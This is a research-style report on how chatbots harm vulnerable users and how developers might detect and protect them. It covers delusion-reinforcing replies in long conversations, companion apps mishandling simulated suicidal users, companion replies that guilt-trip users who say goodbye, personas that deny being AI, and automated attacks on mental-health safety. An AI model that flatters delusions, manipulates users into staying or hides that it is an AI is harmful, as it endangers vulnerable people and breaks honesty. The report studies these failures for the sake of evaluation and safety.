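Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 143 test single exchanges. These tests miss a process that can unfold over weeks, in which a chatbot agrees with a mildly odd idea and the user returns with a stranger one. The model then generates its next reply from text that includes both its earlier agreement and the new idea. Each reply may differ only slightly from the last, even when the conversation has moved far from reality.

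Moore and colleagues studied this with transcripts from people who reported delusions or other psychological harm. They gave each model the real conversation up to a particular user message, had it write the next reply, and scored that reply for one of 16 behaviours. They then repeated some tests with more of the earlier conversation.

With 350 extra messages, the model failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Conversation length seemed to matter even after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way. Each additional 100 messages was associated with a rise of about 4 percentage points in delusional behaviour and 6 points in inappropriate relationship behaviour.

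The test probably measures only part of the effect. After scoring each new reply, the researchers discarded it and returned to the original transcript, so a model's own mistakes could not accumulate. Because the transcript kept the original chatbot's replies, a better model may also have been tested on conversations that its own replies would never have led to. The 18 people who came forward about being harmed cannot represent all vulnerable users.

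Deliberate attempts to provoke failures support the same conclusion. When *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) limited its automated attacks to a single turn, their success rate fell from 92–98% to 15–50% across three models.

Newer models do not reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour in 15.6% of the replies that Moore and colleagues scored, compared with about 50% for the older GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (64.1% compared with 56.0%).

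### Testing the product people use

When a company deploys a model as a chatbot, it adds hidden instructions, perhaps a memory of past conversations, and often a character designed to keep people talking. Researchers who connect directly to the model test it without most of these additions.

Moore and colleagues found delusional behaviour in 86.2% of the original replies, but in only 50.3% of the new replies when they ran GPT-4o on the same conversations. The missing product features may explain some of the gap. But the researchers had selected these passages because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, so a second attempt would probably have looked better even in the same product. Also, some of the original replies came from other models.

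Testing the deployed product itself avoids the problem. Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, did this through the public interfaces of two companion apps, Character.AI and Replika, and four general chatbots. A language model played six users, from a 13-year-old girl to a 68-year-old widow. Each user appeared at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan, then with an explicit plan. The researchers kept 960 conversations, and a judge model labelled harmful and protective behaviour in every reply.

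| Product, mid-2026 | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The worst replies often sounded kind. In one conversation, the simulated widow said she was about to end her life, and Replika answered as if she were going to bed. A test that rewarded warmth would have scored that reply highly.

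Recognising a crisis did not guarantee a safe answer either. Grok fully recognised the risk in 85% of conversations but had one of the highest rates of harmful behaviour. When users had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps referred them to crisis help in 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for the general chatbots. When users had a plan, the figures were 17.9% and 96.7%.

The five-instance threshold is a questionable safety measure, because one dangerous reply can matter more than five tactless ones. Nearly half of the conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 contained at least one harmful behaviour, and Liao and colleagues describe these behaviours as isolated miscalibrations. Yet their detailed figures imply about seven instances of harmful information about methods across Claude's 60 conversations with users who had a plan. GPT-5.5 had none, although it ranks below Claude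 in the table.

The study shows that several products behaved dangerously with simulated users, but it doesn't show why. Character.AI and GPT-5.5 differ in both the underlying model and the product built around it. The three Character.AI characters used the same model by default and had similar totals, although the bully shamed suicidal users far more often than the friend did. Separating the effects of the model from those of the product would require testing the same model with and without the product's additions.

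### Whether the judges agree

Nearly all of these results depend on judge models, so their agreement with people matters. A raw percentage can be misleading, because two raters will often agree by luck. Suppose each of them calls 90% of replies safe. By chance alone they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of replies. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

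If the two raters agree on 90% of replies, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Two further studies help show how much agreement between raters varies. In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), three judge models rated replies to therapy clients. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies. The studies measure agreement with different statistics, so only large differences between their results are informative.

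| Study | People with one another | Judge models with people | Judge models with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* | 0.77 (clinicians) | 0.76 (judge added to the clinicians) | — |
| Reese and colleagues | 0.80 (raters without clinical training) | 0.56–0.75 | 0.51–0.70 |
| Moore and colleagues | — | 0.57 | — |
| *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* | — | — | 0.45 on escalation, 0.51 on crisis resources |
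| Jafari and colleagues | 0.09–0.30 (psychiatrists) | — | — |

Liao and colleagues report no comparable figure. Six experts approved the definitions of the behaviours, but the paper does not compare the judge model's labels with human ratings of the conversations. The judge model and GPT-5.5 both came from OpenAI, which could have biased the labels in GPT-5.5's favour, though Claude's lower total suggests that any such bias was not decisive.

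Much of the variation in agreement probably comes from the questions. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the suicide-risk test's design, attributes the test's high agreement partly to having raters answer a smaller set of questions in a fixed sequence. Agreement also varied by question in Reese and colleagues' test. Their best judge model agreed perfectly with people on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help, but a panel of three judge models reached only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished a delusion.

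A developer can therefore make a test more reliable by asking only about things that are easy to spot, but this may leave out what matters most. ChatGPT contributed to Brooks's spiral mainly by encouraging and elaborating his beliefs, a kind of behaviour that judges find hard to identify.

Judge models can also be too generous. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) compared their scores with human ratings of 1,000 conversations and found that the scores broadly followed the human ratings but were inflated. A developer who uses a judge model to set a pass mark should first correct for that inflation with human ratings from the same group of users.

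Human ratings need scrutiny too. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had a 90-minute training session and a detailed scoring guide, yet they disagreed most about replies involving hallucinations, suicide and self-harm. Averaging more ratings would help if the differences were random. The study's overall agreement was 0.27, and by the standard formula for averaged ratings, it would take nine psychiatrists to reach 0.75, a level usually considered excellent.

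But the differences were systematic. One psychiatrist wanted a chatbot to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting the chatbot's limits. Another accepted replies that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. When the second psychiatrist gave a reply 4, the first gave it 2 in 96% of cases, and averaging those scores gives a 3 that represents neither opinion.

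Developers should publish the individual ratings and investigate any reply that even one clinician considers dangerous. If three psychiatrists rate a reply 5, 5 and 1, the average of 3.7 looks acceptable even though one of them considered the reply dangerous.

Some of the disagreement may also come from raters picturing different users. The strictest psychiatrist said the risk depended on how isolated someone was, whom they might consult and what they would do next, none of which the raters knew. Jafari and colleagues did not test whether giving raters the same user profile would bring their ratings closer together. A developer could test this by having clinicians rate the same replies with and without a profile. That would also provide the human check that Kempermann and colleagues lacked.

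## Can the system tell that a user is outside its envelope?

However carefully a developer chooses its testers, some people outside the design envelope will use the product. **Runtime mismatch detection** means recognising during use that the present user or situation lies outside that envelope. It covers three separate problems:

- The input is unlike anything in the system's training data.
- The system's output is likely to be wrong.
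- The user's state makes an ordinary answer dangerous.

Suppose that on the evening he left home, Wongbandue had asked a chatbot for the time of the next train to New York. A chatbot with a timetable would probably have answered this routine question correctly, despite the danger created by who was asking and why.

### Unfamiliar inputs and unreliable outputs

The usual test for an unfamiliar input measures its distance from the training data. A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, and the developer records their average and spread across the training examples. With just one number, the average might be 10 and the standard deviation 2. A new input that scores 17 is then (17 − 10) ÷ 2 = 3.5 standard deviations away, far enough to flag. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) uses a version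 called the Mahalanobis distance, which handles many numbers at once and accounts for how they vary together.

The main tool for detecting unreliable outputs is the system's own confidence score. A system is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and likewise at other levels. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that the networks of the time were often overconfident, but that a simple correction fixed much of this on familiar kinds of data. A system with useful confidence scores can abstain by passing its least certain cases to a person or another sensor.

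*Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues, 2026) measured how much deferring uncertain cases improves accuracy on photographs of wheelchairs. An automated taxi may need to identify whether a passenger's chair is manual or powered, because the type affects the chair's weight and the space it needs. The best classifier correctly labelled 92.1% of 194 test images. When it deferred the 30% it was least confident about, its accuracy on the rest rose to 98.0%.

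Those percentages imply about 15 errors in total, only 3 of them among the 136 images it kept. The 58 deferred images therefore contained about 12 errors and 46 correct answers. Deferring that many correct answers to catch the errors is worthwhile if somebody can check the images, but not if the passenger is left waiting at the kerb.

The test also has gaps. The classifier recognised 94.8% of manual wheelchairs but only 83.7% of powered ones. The deferral figures come from clear photographs. Ahmed and colleagues also rejected 116 candidate images because they showed children, which protects the children's privacy but leaves the classifier's performance on children's wheelchairs largely untested.

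Human reviewers may also overlook some users. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment about automated vehicles that tracked the eye movements of 1,272 people. Participants paid less attention to people with reduced mobility than to other demographic categories. They were not checking a camera's output, but the finding is a reason to test the reviewers as well as the classifier.

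Distance and confidence don't measure the user's state. For example, someone with a delusion about a secret formula may ask a chatbot to check a line of algebra. The message is fluent and resembles millions of others, and the chatbot may be justifiably confident in its answer. To detect this user, the system needs a classifier that estimates a person's state from the whole conversation, and perhaps from their history with the product.

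### The wheelchair user who moves backwards

A system can become more confident with more data and still be wrong. Jutta Treviranus directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University. In *We Count*, a talk for the World Wide Web Consortium, she describes tests she ran in 2015 on models that guide automated vehicles through intersections. She used the example of a friend who propels her wheelchair backwards and erratically. All the models would have driven on and run her friend over. The developers suggested trying again once the models had been trained on more examples of wheelchair users. When Treviranus did, the newer models produced the same decision with greater confidence.

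Simple probability shows how that could happen. Suppose a model was trained on *n* wheelchair users, all moving forwards. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the next one will also move forwards is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). That is 92% after 10 examples and 99.9% after 1,000. Driving models are far more complicated, but more data of the same kind can similarly remove the remaining uncertainty that might have made a vehicle slow down.

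Measuring how far the camera image is from the training data might not help either, because the wheelchair itself would resemble ones in that data. Checking the chair's movement might help, but only once the friend had started to move.

The story is poorly documented, however. Treviranus's talk names no developers and gives no test procedure, data or number of models. An earlier article by Treviranus (2017), in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!*, describes a friend called Adam who moves backwards in his wheelchair with his feet. It warns that automated vehicles may misunderstand people like him but mentions no test of driving models, which is surprising if the test took place in 2015. (The friend in the talk is a woman, so these may be two people.)

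The story has also changed in the retelling. Moura (2022), in *Addressing Disability & Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles*, presents it as anecdotal evidence and adds that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person. In the talk, Treviranus instead blames the models' confident prediction that people in wheelchairs move forwards. These failures need different remedies, because more pictures of wheelchairs could help a system recognise them but would do little to correct a wrong prediction of how they move.

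The better-known *Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) has been miscited in a similar way. It predicts that a system whose training data lacked wheelchairs would "likely" not recognise wheelchair users as pedestrians. The passage reports no test, but Ibrahimi and colleagues cite the report as showing that vehicles often struggle to recognise wheelchair users.

Whittaker and colleagues also describe a much better documented collision. In 2018 an automated Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept switching its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". The switching was a usable sign of an unfamiliar input. A system could slow down when its label for an object keeps changing, even if it never settles on the right one.

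### What recent tests on wheelchair users found

Research suggests that camera-based systems can detect wheelchair users well if they are suitably trained. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) trained seven detection systems on video of people using mobility aids and scored them by mean average precision, which combines how many people a system finds with how accurately it labels and locates them. The best system overall scored 72.2 out of 100 for people alone in wheelchairs, 44.1 for pedestrians without mobility aids and 8.8 for people with canes.

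The systems often labelled cane users as ordinary pedestrians, which makes the low score for canes less alarming. A car would still detect a person, though it might overestimate how fast they can cross.

The wheelchair result is also less reassuring than it looks. The people in the video were graduate students pretending to need the aids. They were filmed in one car park, with three wheelchairs and a camera on a four-metre pole. Some of the test images came from the same recording as most of the training images. None of the nine categories covers someone moving backwards.

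Other studies show that recognition depends on a pedestrian's size and on how much of the body is visible. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) found that eight detectors that are now old had a 20.14% higher miss rate for children than for adults. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that detectors struggled most when something hid a pedestrian's lower body, as a parked car often does. None of these studies tested a complete vehicle, which may combine cameras with radar or laser sensors, so they do not show how often vehicles on the road miss wheelchair users.

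### Why most flags can be wrong

A chatbot that tries to detect users in crisis is looking for a very small group. Two measures describe how well it does this: **sensitivity**, the share of at-risk users it flags, and **specificity**, the share of users not at risk that it doesn't flag.

Suppose a detector looks for the estimated 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, which sounds excellent. Among a million users:

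- 1,500 show these signs. The detector catches 1,350 and misses 150.
- 998,500 do not. The detector wrongly flags 1% of them, or 9,985 people.

Of the 11,335 flags, 1,350 are right, or about 12%. Catching all 1,500 people would raise that only to 13%, because nearly all the errors come from the much larger group. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut the false flags to about 1,000 and raise the share of correct flags to about 57%.

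The table repeats the calculation for other groups, keeping sensitivity at 90%. The figure for users under 18 is invented.

| Group | Share of users | Flags that are right at 99% specificity | Flags that are right at 99.9% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 6% | 39% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 12% | 57% |
| Under 18 | 10% | 91% | 99% |

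With 1.2 billion weekly users, the suicide detector would produce about 13.6 million flags a week at 99% specificity and 2.8 million at 99.9%. It would miss 180,000 people in both cases. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Predicting a future suicide is even harder than spotting an explicit plan. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed models built mostly from health data. For most of the models, at most 1% of the people flagged as likely to die by suicide did so.

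The 90% sensitivity also applies only to people who show explicit signs. If another 1,500 users are in equal danger but hide it, the detector catches 1,350 of 3,000, and its real sensitivity is 45%.

Requiring a second, independent sign can make flags much more accurate. Suppose a system flags only users who trigger two detectors, and the detectors' mistakes are unrelated. It catches 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the people at risk, or 1,215. It wrongly flags 0.01 × 0.01 of everyone else, or about 100 people, so 92% of its flags are right. However, it misses 285 people at risk, compared with 150 for a single detector. Two classifiers that read the same message would tend to make the same mistakes, so the second sign should come from somewhere else, such as an earlier conversation.

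Whether 12% is good enough depends on what happens after a flag. It may be fine if the flag leads to a gentle question, but it would be unacceptable if the flag leads to a call to the police.

### Detecting suicidal crisis and psychosis

Developers have published far more about how chatbots reply in a crisis than about how accurately they detect one. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models' replies were over 95% reliable in long, deliberately difficult conversations. A mental health test in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also evaluates replies, checking whether a model avoids prohibited content when a user shows signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. A model could pass this test without detecting those signs if it were careful with everyone.

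Detection matters more when a product treats flagged users differently. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, which the company said applied safety guidelines more consistently. If the detector misses the distress, the user stays with the ordinary model.

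OpenAI disclosed in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity, and said it was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more people who are in no danger. In the example above, letting specificity fall from 99.9% to 99% adds almost 9,000 false flags per million users. Neither OpenAI's October 2025 announcement nor its May 2026 one gives error rates for its detectors.

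Grok's 85% recognition rate in the independent test by Liao and colleagues is a rough measure of sensitivity. But every simulated user was suicidal, so a chatbot that treated every conversation as a crisis would have scored 100%. Measuring specificity would require a comparison group of users who were sad, joking, writing crime fiction or worried about a friend.

Psychosis is harder to detect than an explicit suicide plan, because the evidence often lies outside the conversation. Someone who writes that a neighbour is watching them may be delusional or may be right. A burst of long messages at four in the morning could come from a person in a manic episode, a student with a deadline or a nurse on a night shift. A classifier has a much better chance when the claim is plainly impossible, such as aircraft stealing a person's thoughts.

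### Detecting cognitive impairment from language

Researchers have tried for years to detect dementia from speech, usually under much easier conditions than a chatbot faces. Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Disfluencies and Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*, reached 89.6% accuracy on a standard test of 48 speakers, half of whom had Alzheimer's disease. Every speaker described the same picture aloud.

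Milder impairment is harder to detect. *Early Dementia Detection Using Multiple Spontaneous Speech Prompts* (Tao et al., 2025) describes a competition to classify speakers as healthy, mildly impaired or having dementia. The organisers' baseline systems reached an F1 score of 55.0%, where 100% would mean no missed or false identifications. Competitors could improve on that, but so low a baseline shows that the task is far from solved.

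Even a detector that scores 89.6% would be useless for screening chatbot users. Suppose 0.07% of users have dementia, in line with the lower planning figure for ChatGPT, and the detector's sensitivity and specificity are both 89.6%. Among a million users, it would catch 627 of the 700 people with dementia and wrongly flag about 104,000 others, so only about 0.6% of the people it flagged would have dementia.

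Typed chat also removes much of the evidence a recording would contain, such as pauses and repeated words. Autocorrect may have changed the message, or a relative may have helped write it. Garbled text like Wongbandue's can come from confusion after a stroke, but also from dyslexia, writing in a second language or typing on a bus.

### Predicting age

ChatGPT tries to infer age more openly than any other personal characteristic. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user discusses. When the estimate is uncertain, the account gets the more protective settings.

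*Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* (Keegan) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the age-prediction model classified minors as adults about 12% of the time. At that rate, about 12,000 of every 100,000 users under 18 would get the adult version.

Neither of OpenAI's pages gives an error rate for adults, though TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that the model has placed some of them in the teenage version. If it did this to 5% of adults, it would wrongly flag 45,000 of them alongside the 88,000 minors it correctly identified, and 66% of its flags would be right. That is far better than the suicide detector's 12%, even though the assumed error rate for adults is five times as high, because teenagers are much more common than users planning suicide.

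Age is also easier to check than whether someone is currently suicidal, which no document can show. An adult whom the model misclassifies can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company.

Verification also creates a smaller gap, because OpenAI stops predicting users' ages once they have verified them. If a child later borrows a parent's verified account, the age model will not detect that the person typing is outside the design envelope.

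### How detection changes over a long conversation

A longer conversation gives a detector more evidence and more chances to be wrong. Suppose a classifier reads each message separately and wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000. Over 100 messages, the chance of at least one false flag is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. To keep that chance at 1% for a harmless user, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one message in 10,000.

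Sensitivity improves in the same way. If a classifier catches only 30% of the messages that reveal a crisis, it will catch 1 − 0.7^5 = 83% of users who send five of them. Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which they rarely are, because a classifier that misclassifies one message because of how the user speaks will probably do so again.

A system that reads each message separately also misses danger that appears only when they are read together. Someone might say on Monday that they want to die, then ask on Thursday how to find a new home for a dog. The second message is fluent, kind and harmless on its own.

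OpenAI's safety summaries address this problem by carrying notes from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reported in May 2026 that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in tests of long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 39% in tests across several conversations. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

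The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower score matters because a false note can affect several later conversations. OpenAI limits this risk by using the notes only for serious safety concerns. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the notes, which suggests they do little damage to everyday chats.

A slow change is harder to catch than a sudden one. If a detector compares each message only with the last few, it will miss a delusion that grows a little each day. Comparing today's messages with the same person's messages from three months ago might reveal it, but the company would have to keep and analyse months of private conversation. The safety summaries do not solve this problem, because they do not cover delusions.

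### Asking, inferring and listening to other people

A system can learn about a user's state in three ways: the user says so, the system infers it, or somebody else reports it.

What users say about themselves is usually the best evidence. Wongbandue's messages about his stroke and confusion revealed more than any analysis of his spelling could have. Disclosure also lets users decide whether they want extra protection. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* notes that adults can choose additional safety settings, so someone with bipolar disorder could turn them on while they are well.

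But disclosure fails when people are ashamed, fear the consequences or don't know that anything is wrong. Someone with undiagnosed dementia cannot report it, and a person in a manic episode may feel better than ever.

Inference can identify some of these people, though with the errors described above. It works best when the question is narrow. For example, a classifier could detect when a user sincerely asks whether the chatbot is a real person. Like a sensor that detects when someone is too close to an air bag, it would look for a dangerous situation rather than a type of person, so it would not need to diagnose anyone. It would have had several chances to flag Wongbandue's conversations, and it would also protect lonely users with no impairment.

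Relatives and carers can report evidence from outside the conversation, so they are less likely to make the same errors as the classifier. Wongbandue's wife knew about his confusion months before any doctor could assess it. But companies have reason to be careful, because a controlling partner could report someone as unstable to cut off their access to help. A company also has to confirm who is reporting and which account they mean.

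Existing products give little weight to reports from people other than the user. OpenAI's help page says that parents cannot verify a teenager's age on the teenager's behalf. A mother who knows that her son is 15 and that ChatGPT treats him as an adult can only ask him to correct it. Her report could prompt a closer look at his age without settling it. This would make use of what she knows while limiting the damage if a report were false.

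### The case against inferring disability or illness

Many disabled people object to systems that try to detect disability, even accurate ones. Whittaker and colleagues point out that a diagnosis can have profound consequences whether or not it is right, and they ask how people could opt out beforehand.

Moura adds that disabled people already face excessive surveillance, and that data about their disabilities can expose them to discrimination. Anonymity protects them less than it does others, because someone with very unusual needs can be easy to re-identify. Treviranus says that people who need special treatment have to trade their privacy for it.

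Age prediction already involves a trade of this kind. A user can stop OpenAI from predicting their age by verifying it, where that option is available, which means giving a selfie or an identity document to Persona. Persona deletes these within seven days and OpenAI never receives them, but the user still has to share personal information to avoid the prediction.

A label can also make a system treat someone worse. Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models in *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*. They gave the models 3,157 descriptions of a pedestrian who intended to cross the road, then changed only the pedestrian's personal characteristics. One small model, Qwen-3, typically chose to stop about 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time when the description called the pedestrian "paralysed". Llama-3.1 stopped for 95% of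 pedestrians described as "paralysed" and for at least 99.6% of those in every other disability category.

These were older general-purpose models answering questions about text, and no vehicle was involved. Some of the models may have interpreted "paralysed" to mean that the person could not step into the road. But in both cases, the information that should have made the answers most cautious made them less cautious. A developer who adds a disability detector therefore needs to test whether the rest of the system treats flagged people better or worse.

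The law may restrict inference too. European data protection law gives health information special protection. In a 2022 case about Lithuanian officials' declarations of interests, the EU's Court of Justice held that this protection also covers sensitive facts that someone could deduce from other data. A company that infers from typing patterns that a user may have dementia would probably need the user's explicit consent or another specific legal ground.

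The objections do not apply equally to every detector. Someone who writes that they plan to kill themselves tonight has disclosed the danger, so ignoring it would not protect their privacy. A system that searches months of recipes and work emails for signs of early dementia uncovers something the person may not know and did not ask about. The first kind of detection is also far more accurate, so both the privacy objection and the statistical objection are weaker for it than for the second.

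### What detectors can and cannot find now

Detection is most reliable when the evidence is explicit. Current language models can recognise a stated suicide plan, a disclosed stroke or a repeated question about whether the chatbot is human, although developers have not published how often their products detect them. A product that does not act on such statements has a design problem, because the information is already in the conversation. Image systems can also identify many of their own doubtful cases if the picture is clear and the case resembles something in the training data.

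Age prediction works well enough to protect many teenagers but makes too many errors to be the only safeguard. Crises that build over several conversations are becoming easier to detect, at least when they involve suicide or violence. Psychosis and mania are only partly detectable, because impossible claims are much easier to catch than plausible ones.

No method described here can reliably identify someone who hides suicidal thoughts, someone whose delusion produces only sensible questions, or a man with undiagnosed dementia who types a short, clear message. Isolation is just as hard to detect, because a user who has nobody at home may write exactly like one who lives with family. More computing power will not help if the evidence never enters the conversation, so these users need protections that do not depend on anyone identifying them as at risk.

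## Choosing protections, including those that need no detection

A developer that cannot identify every user at risk can still protect them in four ways. It can make the product safer for everyone, respond when a detector flags someone, offer settings that users or carers choose, or keep a whole group out. The choice determines who is protected and how easily the developer will notice when the protection fails.

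| Protection | Whom it reaches | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe default, such as never claiming to be human | Every user | It is too weak for some users, or it irritates the rest until the company drops it | Injuries among people no detector had flagged; complaints |
| Response to a flag, such as a question about suicide | Users the detector flags | It misses people who hide their state and interrupts people who are fine | False flags bring complaints, but misses stay invisible until an injury |
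| Setting chosen by a user or carer, such as a time limit | People who know about it and expect to need it | Few turn it on, some turn it off in a crisis, and a controlling relative can abuse it | Low take-up; settings switched off shortly before an injury |
| Exclusion, such as a ban on under-18s | Members of the group whom the company identifies | People lie to get in, or move to a worse product | Hardly at all, because the company no longer sees them |

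People complain when a protection gets in their way, but seldom when one is missing. A company that adjusts its product in response to complaints will therefore tend to loosen its protections. Safe defaults at least work without detecting who needs them, as gentler air bags did.

### When a suspicion justifies acting

Suppose a user is at risk with probability p. Acting averts harm B if the risk is real and costs C if it is not. The expected benefit is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so acting is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which rearranges to:

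p > C ÷ (C + B)

If B is 100, a gentle check-in, such as asking whether someone is thinking of suicide, might have a harm of 1, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 101, or about 1%. A drastic step, such as sending the police, might have a harm of 50, which gives a threshold of 50 ÷ 150, or about 33%. The suicide detector in the earlier example was right for 12% of the people it flagged, which is well above the threshold for a check-in but below the threshold for sending the police.

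The check-in also helps show who is in danger. If 80% of people in danger and 5% of others answer yes, a yes raises the probability of danger from 12% to 69%. A no lowers it to about 3%, which is still high enough to justify another gentle question later. Starting with the mildest step therefore lets a system reserve drastic steps for people who probably need them.

A drastic step should be compared with the mild one as well as with doing nothing. If the check-in averts 60 of the 100 units of harm, sending the police can avert at most another 40, and sending them needlessly does 49 more units of harm than a needless check-in. The threshold for sending them therefore rises to 49 ÷ (49 + 40), or 55%.

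For a safe default, p is the share of all users who are at risk. If that share is 0.15%, a default that averts 100 units of harm for each at-risk user is worthwhile if it does less than about 0.15 units of harm to each of the other users. An honest answer to "Are you real?" probably falls below that limit, but asking every user about suicide, which does 1 unit of harm to each, does not.

Defaults look better still when some users hide their risk. Suppose that 1,500 of a million users show signs of suicidal planning. A default that burdens each person by 0.1 units has a net benefit of about 50,000 units, compared with about 125,000 for a check-in with flagged users. But if another 1,500 users hide their intentions, the default's net benefit rises to about 200,000 while the check-in's hardly changes. This assumes that both measures avert the full 100 units of harm for each at-risk person they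 reach, and a default will often avert less.

People disagree about the values of C and B. B depends on how often the measure works. If a check-in prevents harm only one time in ten, B falls to 10 and the threshold rises from 1% to 9%. C varies from person to person. A mistaken police visit may embarrass one person and put another in hospital against their will. A company may also include lost engagement in C, but its users have no reason to accept that.

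A protective measure can harm the people it is meant to help. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg might stop confiding in ChatGPT if she thought it would call the police. The formula's C covers only people who are not at risk, so a developer has to subtract this harm from B. The developer should also publish the values it used and say who chose them.

### Reminders and honest personas

Most people already know when they are talking to a chatbot. In a persuasion experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who saw no AI label said afterwards that they had talked with a chatbot, compared with 99% of those who saw one. Telling participants that the chatbot intended to persuade them did reduce its influence. But the participants were all able to complete an online survey, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether people with dementia would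 know they were talking to a chatbot.

Repeated reminders that a chatbot is not a person may do harm. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a February 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that people often confide in chatbots because they know a machine will not judge them, and that a reminder could make an isolated person feel more alone and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts.

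The worry that reminders could sadden users was not based on a trial of reminders, but users' accounts make it credible. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) was sad to be confiding in an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". A user quoted in *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) felt lonelier when they remembered that the character was fictitious. These accounts don't show how often reminders cause distress.

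The case for honest answers is stronger than the case for timed reminders, because an honest answer comes when someone who may be mistaken wants to know. Wongbandue, for example, asked several times.

An instruction alone is not enough to make a persona answer honestly when asked whether it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) reports that longer persona descriptions made models less likely to admit to being AI, even when the descriptions did not mention such questions. In models from Hume, a voice-AI company, adding an instruction to disclose when asked consistently increased disclosure with text input but hardly changed it with speech. People who cannot read a written notice are especially likely to use speech, so a developer should test both text and speech.

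### Breaks and time limits

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers did not assign people to heavy or light use, and lonely people may chat more, so the finding does not show that breaks would help.

Online gambling offers a rough guide to how many people obey a prompt to stop. Auer and Griffiths (2015) studied a pop-up message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. Almost everyone kept playing: players stopped in 0.67% of sessions after a simple message and about twice as often, in 1.39%, after one with more personal feedback.

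A companion's replies can also counteract a prompt to take a break. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with tactics such as guilt. In experiments, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Removing such replies is a safe default that takes very little away from users, and developers should do it before adding any reminder.

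Time limits also miss harm that happens quickly. Wongbandue's conversation was so short that a reminder after three hours of continuous chat would probably never have appeared.

### Crisis referral and handover to a person

*When Compliance Is Not Safety* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Arguedas-Chacón and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that tested consumer chatbots with simulated adolescent crises. Fewer than half of the replies were clinically appropriate, and only 36% referred the user to a specific crisis resource. Companion chatbots did much worse than general assistants.

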